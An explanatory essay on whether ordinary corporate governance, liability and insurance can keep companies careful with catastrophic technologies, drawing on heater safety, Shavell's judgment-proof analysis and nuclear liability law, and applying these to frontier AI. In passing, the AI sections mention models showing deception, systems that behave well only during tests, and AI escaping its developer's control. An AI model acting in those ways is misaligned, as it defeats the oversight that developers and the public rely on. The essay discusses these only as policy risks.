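# Does conventional corporate governance suit technologies that could cause a catastrophe?

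## How companies are kept careful with ordinary products

Corporate governance is the set of rules and bodies that direct a company and hold it to account. It includes the board, the auditors and shareholder votes inside the company, and the law that acts on it from outside. Most of these arrangements developed around businesses whose mistakes can be terrible for the people affected but do fairly limited harm overall, such as a bad batch of food or a heater that catches fire. But companies also run nuclear reactors, build airliners and work with dangerous pathogens, and a few now train AI models that some researchers think could do harm on a far larger scale. Lawyers, economists and engineers disagree about whether the usual arrangements can keep such companies careful enough. Their disagreement is easier to follow with some knowledge of how the arrangements work for the products that shaped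 them.

### What a company is

Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, find the same five features in almost every large business in a market economy: legal personality, limited liability, shares that owners can sell, management under a board, and ownership by the people who provide the capital. Legal personality means that the law treats the company as a person, so the company itself owns its factories, signs contracts and appears in court. Neither shareholders nor their personal creditors can take the company's property for themselves.

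Limited liability protects shareholders from the company's creditors. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so if the company owes more than it has, its creditors cannot take the shareholders' personal assets. English company law made this standard only in the mid-nineteenth century, and shareholders in California were personally liable for company debts until 1931. The economic case for limited liability is that investors whose losses are capped can hold small stakes in many companies without monitoring any of them, which makes it cheaper for companies to raise capital.

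Armour and colleagues limit the case for limited liability to people who chose to deal with the company. A bank that lends to a financially shaky heater maker can charge more interest, but a family whose house burns down because of a heater never got to bargain. Armour and colleagues doubt that a company needs limited liability towards people like that family, and suggest that society may gain nothing from it.

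Shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires the managers, monitors them and approves or refuses their larger plans. Delaware law governs many of the largest American companies, and the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section puts every corporation's business and affairs under the board's management or direction. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that directors of an ordinary company owe these duties to the shareholders, who try to enforce them through votes and lawsuits. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally will not second-guess a decision that directors took with care and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly.

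That rule covers decisions, but directors can also do damage by not acting on a problem because nobody told them about it and they never asked. The oversight duty is meant to prevent this by obliging directors to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks and to act on its warnings. Directors owe this duty, which lawyers often call the Caremark duty after a 1996 Delaware case, to the company and its shareholders, so the family with the burned house cannot sue for a breach of it.

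Some companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* section requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named public benefit. The form does more to let directors consider other interests than to protect outsiders, because the people affected gain no right to sue. Only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth, can bring a claim that directors neglected the balance.

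Directors of an ordinary company who sell control of it must normally seek the best price for shareholders. In July 2026, a Delaware court held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have that traditional duty. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as the first written decision on the point. Anthropic and the for-profit arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations.

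According to Armour and colleagues, most of company law deals with three conflicts: managers against shareholders, controlling shareholders against other shareholders, and shareholders against those who have contracts with the company, such as lenders and employees. None of these involves the neighbour whose flat catches fire. Economists call the neighbour's loss an externality, a cost of a company's activity that falls on people outside the company. Societies rely on four tools to make companies take account of externalities: liability, technical standards, board oversight and licensing.

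### Four tools and a heater

Room heaters are a good place to watch the tools at work, because heaters go wrong fairly often and regulators publish the details.

Victims of an unsafe product can sue its manufacturer. HeraldNet's *Coleman sued following deaths linked to heaters* reports that carbon monoxide from a Coleman heater killed an electrician and his stepson in their tent in 1999, and that a Florida jury later awarded their family $10 million. Manufacturers buy liability insurance so that they don't have to pay such awards alone, and the insurer looks at a manufacturer's past claims when it sets the next premium. A bad safety record therefore costs money every year, even when no case is in court. Insurers also sue. *Insurers sue Electrolux and Target over recalled Frigidaire mini-fridge fire* (Romero, 2026) reports that two of them sued over a fire in a Minnesota office building.

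Committees write technical standards, which are specifications that products should meet, and testing companies certify products against them. In the United States the standard for movable electric heaters is UL 1278. A May 2025 revision requires most movable heaters to have a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips over, and it bans twist-on connectors in nearly all internal wiring. Manufacturers have time to adapt. Intertek, a certifier, will withdraw certifications that don't meet the revised standard after 12 December 2028 (Intertek, *Standards Update Notice*, 2025).

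These revisions draw on accident records. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a 2003 government report on portable fans used 33 investigations of incidents with power cords, and it led the fan and heater committees to set up a joint group on cords the following year.

However, committees can only write rules for hazards they have thought of. *A Preliminary Analysis of Hyperthermia Deaths Associated with Electric Room/Space Heaters* (Lee, 2019) identified five people, four of them small children, who died between January 2008 and August 2018 because a heater that seemed to be working normally had overheated the room. The standard dealt with fire but not with overheated rooms. Lee's laboratory put a UL 1278-listed heater from one of these cases, switched off, in an oven to see at what temperature its thermostat or safety cut-out would trip. Neither had tripped when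 the test ended at 122°F (50°C).

Board oversight matters because the company usually hears about a fault before anyone else does. In a well-run company, complaints to customer service reach the directors, who order a recall before the injuries mount. American manufacturers must also tell the federal regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), about dangerous defects immediately. Between 1993 and 2004, the Kansas heater maker Vornado received more than 300 reports of heaters overheating, melting, smoking or catching fire and failed to pass them on in time, according to CPSC's *Vornado Trust to Pay $500,000 Civil Penalty for Failure to Report Defects* (2008). The manufacturer no longer existed by the time of the penalty, and a trust paid on its behalf.

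A successor company under the same name then ran into the same trouble. CPSC's *Vornado Agrees to Pay $7.5 Million Civil Penalty* charges that it investigated several reports of fires in another model without immediately notifying the regulator. In December 2017 a 90-year-old man in Minnesota died in a fire involving one of these heaters, and the recall followed in April 2018. The second penalty was fifteen times the first, and the settlement also required a compliance programme, internal controls on reporting, and annual reports to the regulator for three years. Neither settlement establishes what the people at the top of the company knew.

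Licensing means a company needs an authority's permission to sell or operate something, and the authority can withdraw that permission. Electric heaters can be sold in the United States without it, but gas heaters in the Australian state of Victoria need acceptance, and one type lost it. Sonia Sofianopoulos died in Victoria in July 2017 of carbon monoxide poisoning from an open-flued gas heater, a design that can draw exhaust gas back into a well-sealed home when a kitchen or bathroom fan is running. The state regulator, Energy Safe Victoria, found "a number of failures with the product certification process" (*Heritage gas heaters*, 2018), and the manufacturer ended production.

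In August 2018, a coroner recommended phasing out all open-flued heaters. A revised standard came out in November 2021, and in August 2022 the regulator stopped accepting open-flued heaters that did not meet it and banned their sale. This was twelve years after two earlier deaths from such heaters, which the Victorian Government dates to May 2010.

### What the tools rely on

Even for heaters, the record is mixed. The CPSC credits its own work with part of a fifty-year decline in injuries from consumer products, but still estimates that product-related deaths, injuries and property damage cost more than $1 trillion a year. Over time, though, the tools do help. Faults come to light, somebody pays, and the next heater is a bit safer. This depends on some facts about the harm that are easy to overlook because they are nearly always true of heaters.

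The first is that harm is frequent. CPSC's *Reducing Fire Hazards for Portable Electric Heaters* estimates that these heaters were involved in about 1,100 American fires a year in 2005–2007. That gives insurers enough data to price the risk and standards committees enough cases to see a pattern. Frequent harm also exposes a bad model quickly. DREO began selling a heater in September 2025, and about a year later it had 17 reports of heaters igniting and was recalling them, according to CPSC's *Electric Heaters* notice.

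Harm from ordinary products is also small compared with the company's assets. When Vornado recalled another model in June 2026, after 32 reports of overheating, including eight fires, it offered full refunds on about 255,000 heaters that had cost $40 to $50 each, according to CPSC's *Vornado Air Recalls SRTH Small Room Tower Heaters Due to Fire Hazard* (2026). If every buyer claimed, the refunds would total roughly $10–13 million, a sum a manufacturer can plan for. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay what a court might award, and the threat of a lawsuit deters such a company less.

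The harm also has to be traceable. A burned heater leaves remains, often with a model number on them, and after the Minnesota fire Vornado confirmed which of its models was involved. The harm has to be insurable too, which in practice means many modest losses that don't all happen at once, so that the premiums collected from all customers cover the few who make claims. And someone must be able to correct the fault afterwards. A recall can't help the people who have died, but it can prevent more fires, and a revised standard can keep the fault out of later models.

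### Catastrophic potential

Each of these conditions can fail:

- Frequency: a new aircraft type can fly for a year or more without a crash, and that clean record is weak evidence about a rare flaw in its design.
- Size: an accident at a single reactor can cost more than the company that runs it is worth.
- Traceability: if a virus escapes from a pathogen laboratory, doctors may notice the outbreak only weeks later, when it is hard to tell from one that began with an infected animal.
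- Insurability: many thousands of businesses may use the same frontier AI model, so one fault could bring in all their claims at once.
- Correction: once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable computers can then run, it cannot recall the copies.

A technology has catastrophic potential if one failure could cause harm far beyond what the responsible company could pay for or anyone could reverse. Harm that is rare, untraceable or uninsurable weakens the tools that keep companies careful even when the sums are modest, and weakens them much more when the sums are large. Technologies differ in which of these problems they pose. Airliner crashes are rare, but investigators usually find the cause and insurers routinely cover airlines. It is easy to identify which reactor melted down, but hard to pay for the damage.

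Frontier AI has the shortest record of these technologies, so people disagree most about how to classify it. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and SpaceX also train large models, and Chinese developers such as Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, are some months behind the leaders.

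## The argument that ordinary tools fail, and the replies

Critics of the ordinary tools often make several arguments without distinguishing them. Some are about what a company can pay, one is about learning from mistakes, and others are about rivals and governments. A reader can accept one and reject the rest, so it helps to consider them separately. Most of these arguments are older than the worry about AI, and their early versions tend to use nuclear power stations as the example.

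### Deterrence stops at the company's assets

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyses a company that could cause more harm than it can pay for. The company treats any loss greater than its assets as if it equalled them, because they are all it can lose. One example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build the plant even if the risk to other people outweighs the benefits, and may then spend too little on safety.

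In the model behind this argument, a company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident costs L, society wants the company to minimise x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral company with assets A, smaller than L, will minimise x + p(x)A. The further A falls below L, the less care the company takes, and below some level of A it takes none.

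Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets and runs a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. A precaution costing $100 million a year would halve the chance, saving society an expected $500 million a year. But the company can lose only its $10 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss only from $10 million a year to $5 million, and it declines to spend the money.

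This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, which Shavell shows is a stronger incentive. If courts regarded the precaution as part of proper care, taking it would free the company from all liability and save it $10 million a year, but that is still only a tenth of what the precaution costs.

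Under strict liability, a larger company would buy the precaution out of self-interest if it had more than $200 billion to lose, and a few technology companies are that large. But size doesn't fully align a company's interest with society's. If the precaution cost $400 million a year, it would still be worthwhile for society, but a company with $700 billion to lose would turn it down.

Shavell also considered remedies, the most obvious of which is to make the company buy insurance. Full cover in the example would cost at least $1 billion a year, and the company would not buy it voluntarily, because 99 percent of the premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to the victims. If the law required full cover and the insurer could check that the precaution was in place, taking the precaution would lower the premium by $500 million, so the company would spend the $100 million needed.

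However, the insurer has to be able to see how careful the company is. It can verify that a utility has installed a safety device, but it may not be able to tell how well the utility trains its operators. In that case, compulsory insurance can make the company less careful, because even its own assets are no longer at stake. The insurer also has to be able to pay, and no private insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss.

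Governments could instead require companies to have large assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that such a rule can shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. A small chemical firm, for example, may be able to pay for the harm it causes on average but not for its worst possible accident. Other remedies include criminal penalties, direct safety regulation and, in a more recent proposal, punitive damages for near misses.

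Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more hopeful about adapting liability to frontier AI. They note that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even where a whole industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver. Going without one was common, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, courts could use a voluntary AI safety standard to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. This would make it easier to prove that a developer was at fault, but it wouldn't increase the developer's ability to pay damages.

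### Limited liability and diversified owners

A company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, collected evidence of this. Tobacco and hazardous-waste businesses put their dangerous activities into separate subsidiaries. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. Owners can also finance a company mostly with secured loans, because secured lenders collect before accident victims do. Or owners can close the company before slow harms such as cancers appear.

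Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay whatever the company cannot, in proportion to their holdings. If a hotel fire did $200 million more damage than the hotel company could pay for, an investor with 5 percent of the shares would owe $10 million. They thought the evidence left the question open, but that defenders of limited liability now had to justify it. Critics replied mainly that courts would struggle to collect from shareholders scattered across many states and countries.

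Even with perfect collection, the proposal would still limit compensation to what the company and its shareholders could pay, as Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge. A trillion-dollar loss would quickly reach that limit. If the $10 billion company's shares were together worth $10 billion, someone who owned $100,000 of them would owe $9.9 million.

Schley, writing in the *Chapman Law Review*, calls limited liability "a phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. Some of them were harmed by asbestos. Hansmann and Kraakman reported that eleven major asbestos companies had gone bankrupt since 1982. The trust set up for victims of one of them, Johns-Manville, had spent its $1.7 billion on 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the rest were worth an estimated $6 billion. They add that victims often settle for less than their losses because they know how little the company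 has, so a shortage of bankruptcies is weak evidence that companies pay in full. Still, Schley is right that most ordinary companies are not bankrupted by such claims, and there is no sample of trillion-dollar accidents to study.

Shareholders might want more caution out of self-interest. Many of them own shares in hundreds of companies, often through a fund, so an accident that damages the whole economy hurts them across their holdings. Armour and Gordon's *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014) developed this argument for banks after the 2008 financial crisis.

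In their example, a bank's shares are worth $1 million. A manager owns half of them, and diversified investors own the other half along with $100 million of shares in other companies. A risky strategy has a 90 percent chance of earning the bank $333,000 and a 10 percent chance of destroying it, in which case the stock market falls by 10 percent. The manager can expect to gain $100,000. The investors can expect the same gain on their bank shares but a $1 million loss on their other shares, which leaves them $900,000 worse off on average.

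Such investors still pay managers to take these risks because they use the usual pay arrangements, which suit companies whose failures hurt mainly themselves. Diversified investors want those companies to take risks, but a manager whose career depends on one company tends to be cautious. Boards therefore grant stock options, which gain value when the share price rises and cost the manager nothing when it falls. The business judgment rule also protects managers from lawsuits over good-faith decisions that turn out badly.

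The share price is no warning either. In the example, investors would suffer the market crash even if they sold their bank shares, so they are better off keeping them, and the price rises as the bank becomes more dangerous. A fund manager could campaign for more caution, but would pay for the campaign while rival funds holding the same shares benefited. The investors who do campaign usually have a large stake in one company and want its share price to rise.

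Armour and Gordon think the case for loosening managers' focus on the share price is clear only for banks, partly because governments rescue failing banks, which weakens deterrence further. An accident at a nuclear plant or an offshore oil well does direct physical damage, for which victims can sue, and the government is more likely to threaten the company than to save it. After BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, American officials hinted that BP might lose its drilling licences, and by 2013 BP had recorded $42.7 billion in costs.

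In a footnote, though, they mention dysfunctional software as a non-financial product that could cause purely economic losses, which victims generally cannot recover in court. A faulty AI model that thousands of businesses rely on could fit that description better than a reactor does.

### When the first error is too large

Standards committees made heaters safer by studying fires, but Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will keep having serious accidents however hard their operators try to learn. Perrow had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and identified two properties that are dangerous together. The first is complex interactions, in which small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators can't understand at the time. The second is tight coupling, in which one step follows another so fast that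 there is no time to recover.

These properties require opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, while complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise. Extra safety devices don't necessarily help, because they add parts that can interact. Perrow claimed that such accidents were inherent in the system, not that they would be frequent. He wanted society to abandon technologies where they could also be catastrophic, such as nuclear power, but thought it could tolerate and improve aviation and chemical plants.

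Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, instead studied organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few serious accidents. On the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, they found that authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem at hand, and that the most junior sailor could halt operations. So central discipline and local improvisation could coexist after all. Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear for an intruder, and a faulty alarm in Wisconsin sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters.

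I find it hard to read the carrier studies as an answer to the worry about a first catastrophic error.

Aircraft carrier crews land planes many times a day, so they get constant practice and make plenty of small mistakes they can learn from. A company that handles a new kind of hazard lacks both the practice and the chance to learn from small mistakes.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a different argument against demanding safety in advance. *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation, preventing dangers before they occur, with resilience, the ability to cope with them afterwards. Wildavsky argued that people predict dangers badly, so a society that allows no trial without a guarantee against error will guard against the wrong things. It will also miss technologies that would have made life safer. This argument is persuasive for most inventions, but resilience depends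 on enough people and institutions surviving the first error to recover from it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI's first error will be a huge one. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot sent to get paperclips broke traffic laws or stole, people would send it back for repair long before they let it run a factory.

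That works for faults that show up in small tasks, but less well for the rare combinations of faults Perrow described or for a system that behaves well only during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

### Competition punishes the careful

If the directors of the $10 billion company buy the precaution anyway, they spend 1 percent of its assets every year, while a rival that skips it can spend the money on computers and staff. Kolt (2024) argues that leading AI laboratories are under heavy pressure to outpace one another and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. The second problem makes the first worse, because a rival that had to pay for its own accidents would gain less by skipping precautions.

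Narayanan and Kapoor reply that carelessness can be bad for business. When a vehicle injures someone, people can usually tell whose product failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. In October 2023, for example, a car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits within weeks, and a year later its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

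Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that this always happens, and they expect some AI products to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Social media companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, and the market did little to restrain them, partly because researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds cause.

Reputation has a further weakness when the harm is catastrophic. Until the first accident, a careful company and a lucky one have the same clean record, so customers have little reason to pay more for the careful one.

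### Only governments can carry the task

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, Tallarita (2023) concluded that unusual company structures struggle to contain the profit motive, a problem that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call amoral drift. The article appeared in December 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back.

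Gatti (2024), reviewing the article in Jotwell, gives the reasoning. If a company binds itself tightly to safety, a competitor can hire its staff and use their knowledge without those restrictions. Investors will also prefer companies that are vaguer about whether profit comes first. So even a perfectly drafted commitment would leave the careful company short of people and money.

Tallarita also argues that control rights could fail. Contracts can't cover every event, so corporate governance gives someone the right to decide what to do with the company's assets when something unforeseen happens. Usually this is enough, since a board can withdraw a product or close a plant. But if an AI system became uncontrollable, the right to switch it off would be worthless. Tallarita therefore wants governments to impose "extraordinary legal controls", like those on nuclear proliferation, and thinks better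 boards, with directors who see risks differently from the developers, would help only in the meantime.

A government's order would not stop an uncontrollable system either, so the argument supports controls on building such systems more than controls on running them. The argument also depends on such a system being possible, which many of Tallarita's opponents dispute. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, defends outside regulation of companies' use of AI on more ordinary grounds and warns against letting companies undermine that regulation.

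### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think the case for exceptional treatment rests on a mistaken view of AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades while people and institutions adapted. New AI methods can arrive suddenly, but somebody must turn them into products, and organisations must then change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their factories around it.

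Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A tool from the health software company Epic, which predicts sepsis, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and medical device regulators add their own checks. Regulators can also learn from accidents. After the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading probably played a part, financial regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading.

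Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions, with disastrous results. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more observation won't reveal whether a war is coming.

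Narayanan and Kapoor favor a policy of resilience. Email filters protect people from fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, and companies that supply biological materials can screen orders regardless of who or what designed the organism. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies, which they think would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They admit that the choice is uncomfortable, because making powerful models widely available helps if AI is a normal technology but could be disastrous if the people who fear uncontrollable superintelligence are right.

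The large gains in AI capability since the essay appeared don't refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor place the main risks in how people deploy AI, not in how fast the methods improve. Kierans and colleagues dispute that the main risks lie in deployment. Before a model's release, a thief could steal it, or it could escape its developer's control. Developers may also use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where outside regulators can't see them. If the danger arises before release, slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection.

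Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier inventions. Its policy conclusions are still close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, since it also opposes slowing the development of defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since restated their position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Downes, who disagrees with the essay, summarises its three objections to extraordinary measures: they restrict people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, they limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, and they bypass the normal processes of government. Tallarita would presumably accept the first charge, since he does not want to wait for a demonstration. Narayanan is fairly optimistic about preparations for catastrophic risks. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, he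 writes, "We have work to do but we're on track."

### Private certification

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, agrees with the critics that frontier AI needs new arrangements but disagrees about who should run them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts that the potential for misuse is high and that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. However, Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly and be a poor choice politically.

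Ball proposes that government authorise and oversee several private bodies that would compete to certify developers. If a developer chose to join, the private body would check that it met a higher standard of care, and in return the developer would gain protection from liability when customers misused its models. Certification would cover the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. Ball prefers this to rules about particular models because such rules quickly become outdated. Many identified frontier models by measures that missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from extra training at a later stage.

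The judgment-proof problem makes the bargain less attractive to developers than it looks. For the company in the worked example, protection from the trillion-dollar claim is worth at most $10 million a year, so it would not accept a $100 million precaution for that alone. Developers would join mainly to escape smaller, more frequent claims, which are the ones for which ordinary liability works best.

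Competition between certifiers is also risky because developers would choose their own inspectors and might prefer lenient ones. Ball recognises that this could cause a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. Their strength would depend on how closely the government watched the certifiers, and that oversight requires some of the expertise that Ball doubts a central regulator can maintain.

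### Regulators fail too

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz complained that people who find a flaw in a market often compare that market with an ideal government that has never existed, when they should compare real institutions with one another. Similarly, showing that liability or board oversight fails does not show that a regulator would do better.

Regulators may know too little, and Shavell notes that safety rules are only as good as the authority's ability to write them. Regulators may also be too strict. Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the complaint that European rules for high-risk AI could lead to "runaway bureaucracy", which would delay useful products without making anyone safer.

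Companies can also weaken or avoid the rules meant to restrain them. Armour and Gordon argue that managers who aim only to raise the share price will often find lobbying cheaper than reducing harm. After the financial crisis, governments agreed that banks should defer a large part of senior executives' bonuses for at least three years. By 2014, lobbying and disagreements between agencies had kept the American rules from taking effect. In Europe, where the law capped bonuses, banks reportedly paid "allowances" that counted as fixed salary.

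Armour and Gordon conclude that relying on regulation alone is unsafe. They would make directors of the most important banks personally liable for negligence towards the bank after large losses, even if the bank survived. Judges know less about financial risk than regulators do, but they are harder to lobby.

Shavell, too, suspected that the flaws in each remedy were a reason to use several at once. A combination helps most when its parts fail for different reasons. If the court, the insurer and the regulator all depend on the company's own account of its safety, they can all miss the same fault.

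## Who pays for a nuclear accident: the Price-Anderson Act and Fukushima

Nuclear power is the standard example of an industry with judgment-proof companies, and governments had to deal with this decades before economists analysed it. In the 1950s American electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors that could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress capped the industry's liability in the Price-Anderson Act, while Japan left its operators' liability unlimited. Both countries have since had a meltdown, though Japan's was far more destructive.

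### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was meant to make money available to victims and to persuade companies to invest by limiting their liability. At first, private insurers offered $60 million of cover and the government promised another $500 million. Amendments in 1975 began to shift the government's share to the reactor owners.

The Act directs claims to the owner of the reactor, whose cover pays no matter which company was at fault. Many companies design, supply and build a nuclear plant, so victims could otherwise spend years proving which of them caused an accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences.

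This arrangement also protects suppliers and lenders, but some still want written assurance of that. Japan's state-backed lenders hesitated over a $40 billion reactor project in Tennessee and Alabama because they feared being held liable for a meltdown in the United States, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. American officials had given them only verbal assurances.

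After an accident, money would come from four sources in turn. The amounts are from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, issued in July 2025.

1. Private insurance pays the first $500 million. Every site must carry this cover, which only one pool of insurers sells. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year.
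2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, every reactor owner in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. These retrospective premiums, which owners pay only after an accident, would raise about $15 billion from the 95 reactors in the scheme.
3. If a court finds that claims may still exceed the money available, owners pay up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
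4. Beyond that, the industry owes nothing. Congress must decide whether to provide more.

The first three layers add up to a little over $16 billion. The total changes as reactors open and close, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the law also requires an inflation adjustment every five years. Owners could pay their share in installments, because the Act limits what they owe for each reactor in a year. The US Senate's *Senate Report 109-99* (2005) shows that Congress was considering raising that limit.

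People who live near a plant depend on the Price-Anderson scheme because every American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents. If claims would use up more than 15 percent of the retrospective premiums, a federal court must approve a plan that sets priorities among the claims.

The Act's authority to cover new reactors was due to expire at the end of 2025. In 2024 Congress extended it to the end of 2065 by changing a single number, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

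### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Private insurers had $140 million available to pay claims, and people could already file them when the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Adjusters advanced living expenses to families and asked them to return what they didn't spend. The insurers got several thousand dollars back.

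The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last litigation ended in 2003. The NRC reports that the insurers paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs. That was roughly half of the first layer, so no other reactor owner had to contribute, and the retrospective premiums remain untested.

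The damage to its own property was a much bigger problem for the plant's owner. The clean-up cost about $1 billion. The NRC now requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, because it feared they might be unable to pay for a clean-up.

The year before the accident, in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*, the Supreme Court rejected a lower court's finding that the cap encouraged owners to be irresponsible. It did so partly because the regulator checked safety before issuing a licence, and partly because an accident could bankrupt the owner even with the cap. Three Mile Island supported the second point. An owner that stood to lose a billion-dollar plant had a strong reason to be careful, whatever it owed the neighbours. But that reason does not grow with the harm, because the owner loses the same plant whether the public's losses are $71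 million or $100 billion.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

According to EBSCO (2024), critics say that the Act is a government subsidy that gives nuclear power an unfair advantage over other energy sources, and that its limits may be too low for a serious accident. The subsidy would be the money that owners save by not having to insure against damage above the cap. Since nobody sells that insurance, economists have to estimate its price.

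Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the Price-Anderson subsidy was worth about $22 million a year per reactor under the rules of the time, extrapolating from what insurers charged for smaller amounts of cover. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

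The estimates differ so much because they depend on how likely the worst accidents are. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the scheme would leave about $84 billion uncovered. The subsidy is worth $8.4 million a year for a reactor that has one such accident every 10,000 years on average, but only $84,000 a year if it has one every million years. There have been too few large accidents to settle which rate is closer to the truth.

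The American Nuclear Society defends the cap by arguing that, without the Act, the first victims to win in court could exhaust the owner's assets and leave the rest with nothing. Many reactor owners could indeed not pay $16 billion alone. But this only justifies the pool, because Congress could keep the retrospective premiums and still make owners liable for damage beyond the pool. The Society also says that many suppliers would probably have stayed out of the industry without some limit on liability. If so, the limit was worth a lot to them, and critics call that benefit a subsidy.

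### Do owners police one another?

Retrospective premiums give every owner a financial interest in the safety of every other owner's plants. A company with 20 reactors could owe about $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

The low chance of an accident weakens each owner's financial interest in the safety of other companies' plants. If better inspections removed a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe at another company's plant, the owner of one reactor would save an average of about $17,000 a year. The saving across all 95 reactors would be about $1.6 million, so inspections might pay for themselves if owners shared the cost, but no small owner would organise them alone. The premium is also the same for every reactor, so the safest owner gets no discount.

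The timing suggests that fear of a backlash against the whole industry did more than retrospective premiums to make companies inspect one another's plants. Congress introduced the premiums in 1975, but the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which companies carry out these inspections, only in 1979, after Three Mile Island had shown owners that an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Japan's electricity companies learned the same thing after Fukushima. By May 2012, none of the country's reactors was running, including those of companies that had nothing to do with the accident. Losing the use of a reactor for years costs an owner far more than $166 million.

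### Japan's unlimited liability

Japan's 1961 Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage makes a reactor's operator liable for an accident even if it was not at fault, unless the cause was an exceptionally severe natural disaster. The operator is the only company liable, and its liability has no upper limit. In 2011 operators had to have ¥120 billion of insurance or similar cover for a large site, and the state could help if claims exceeded that.

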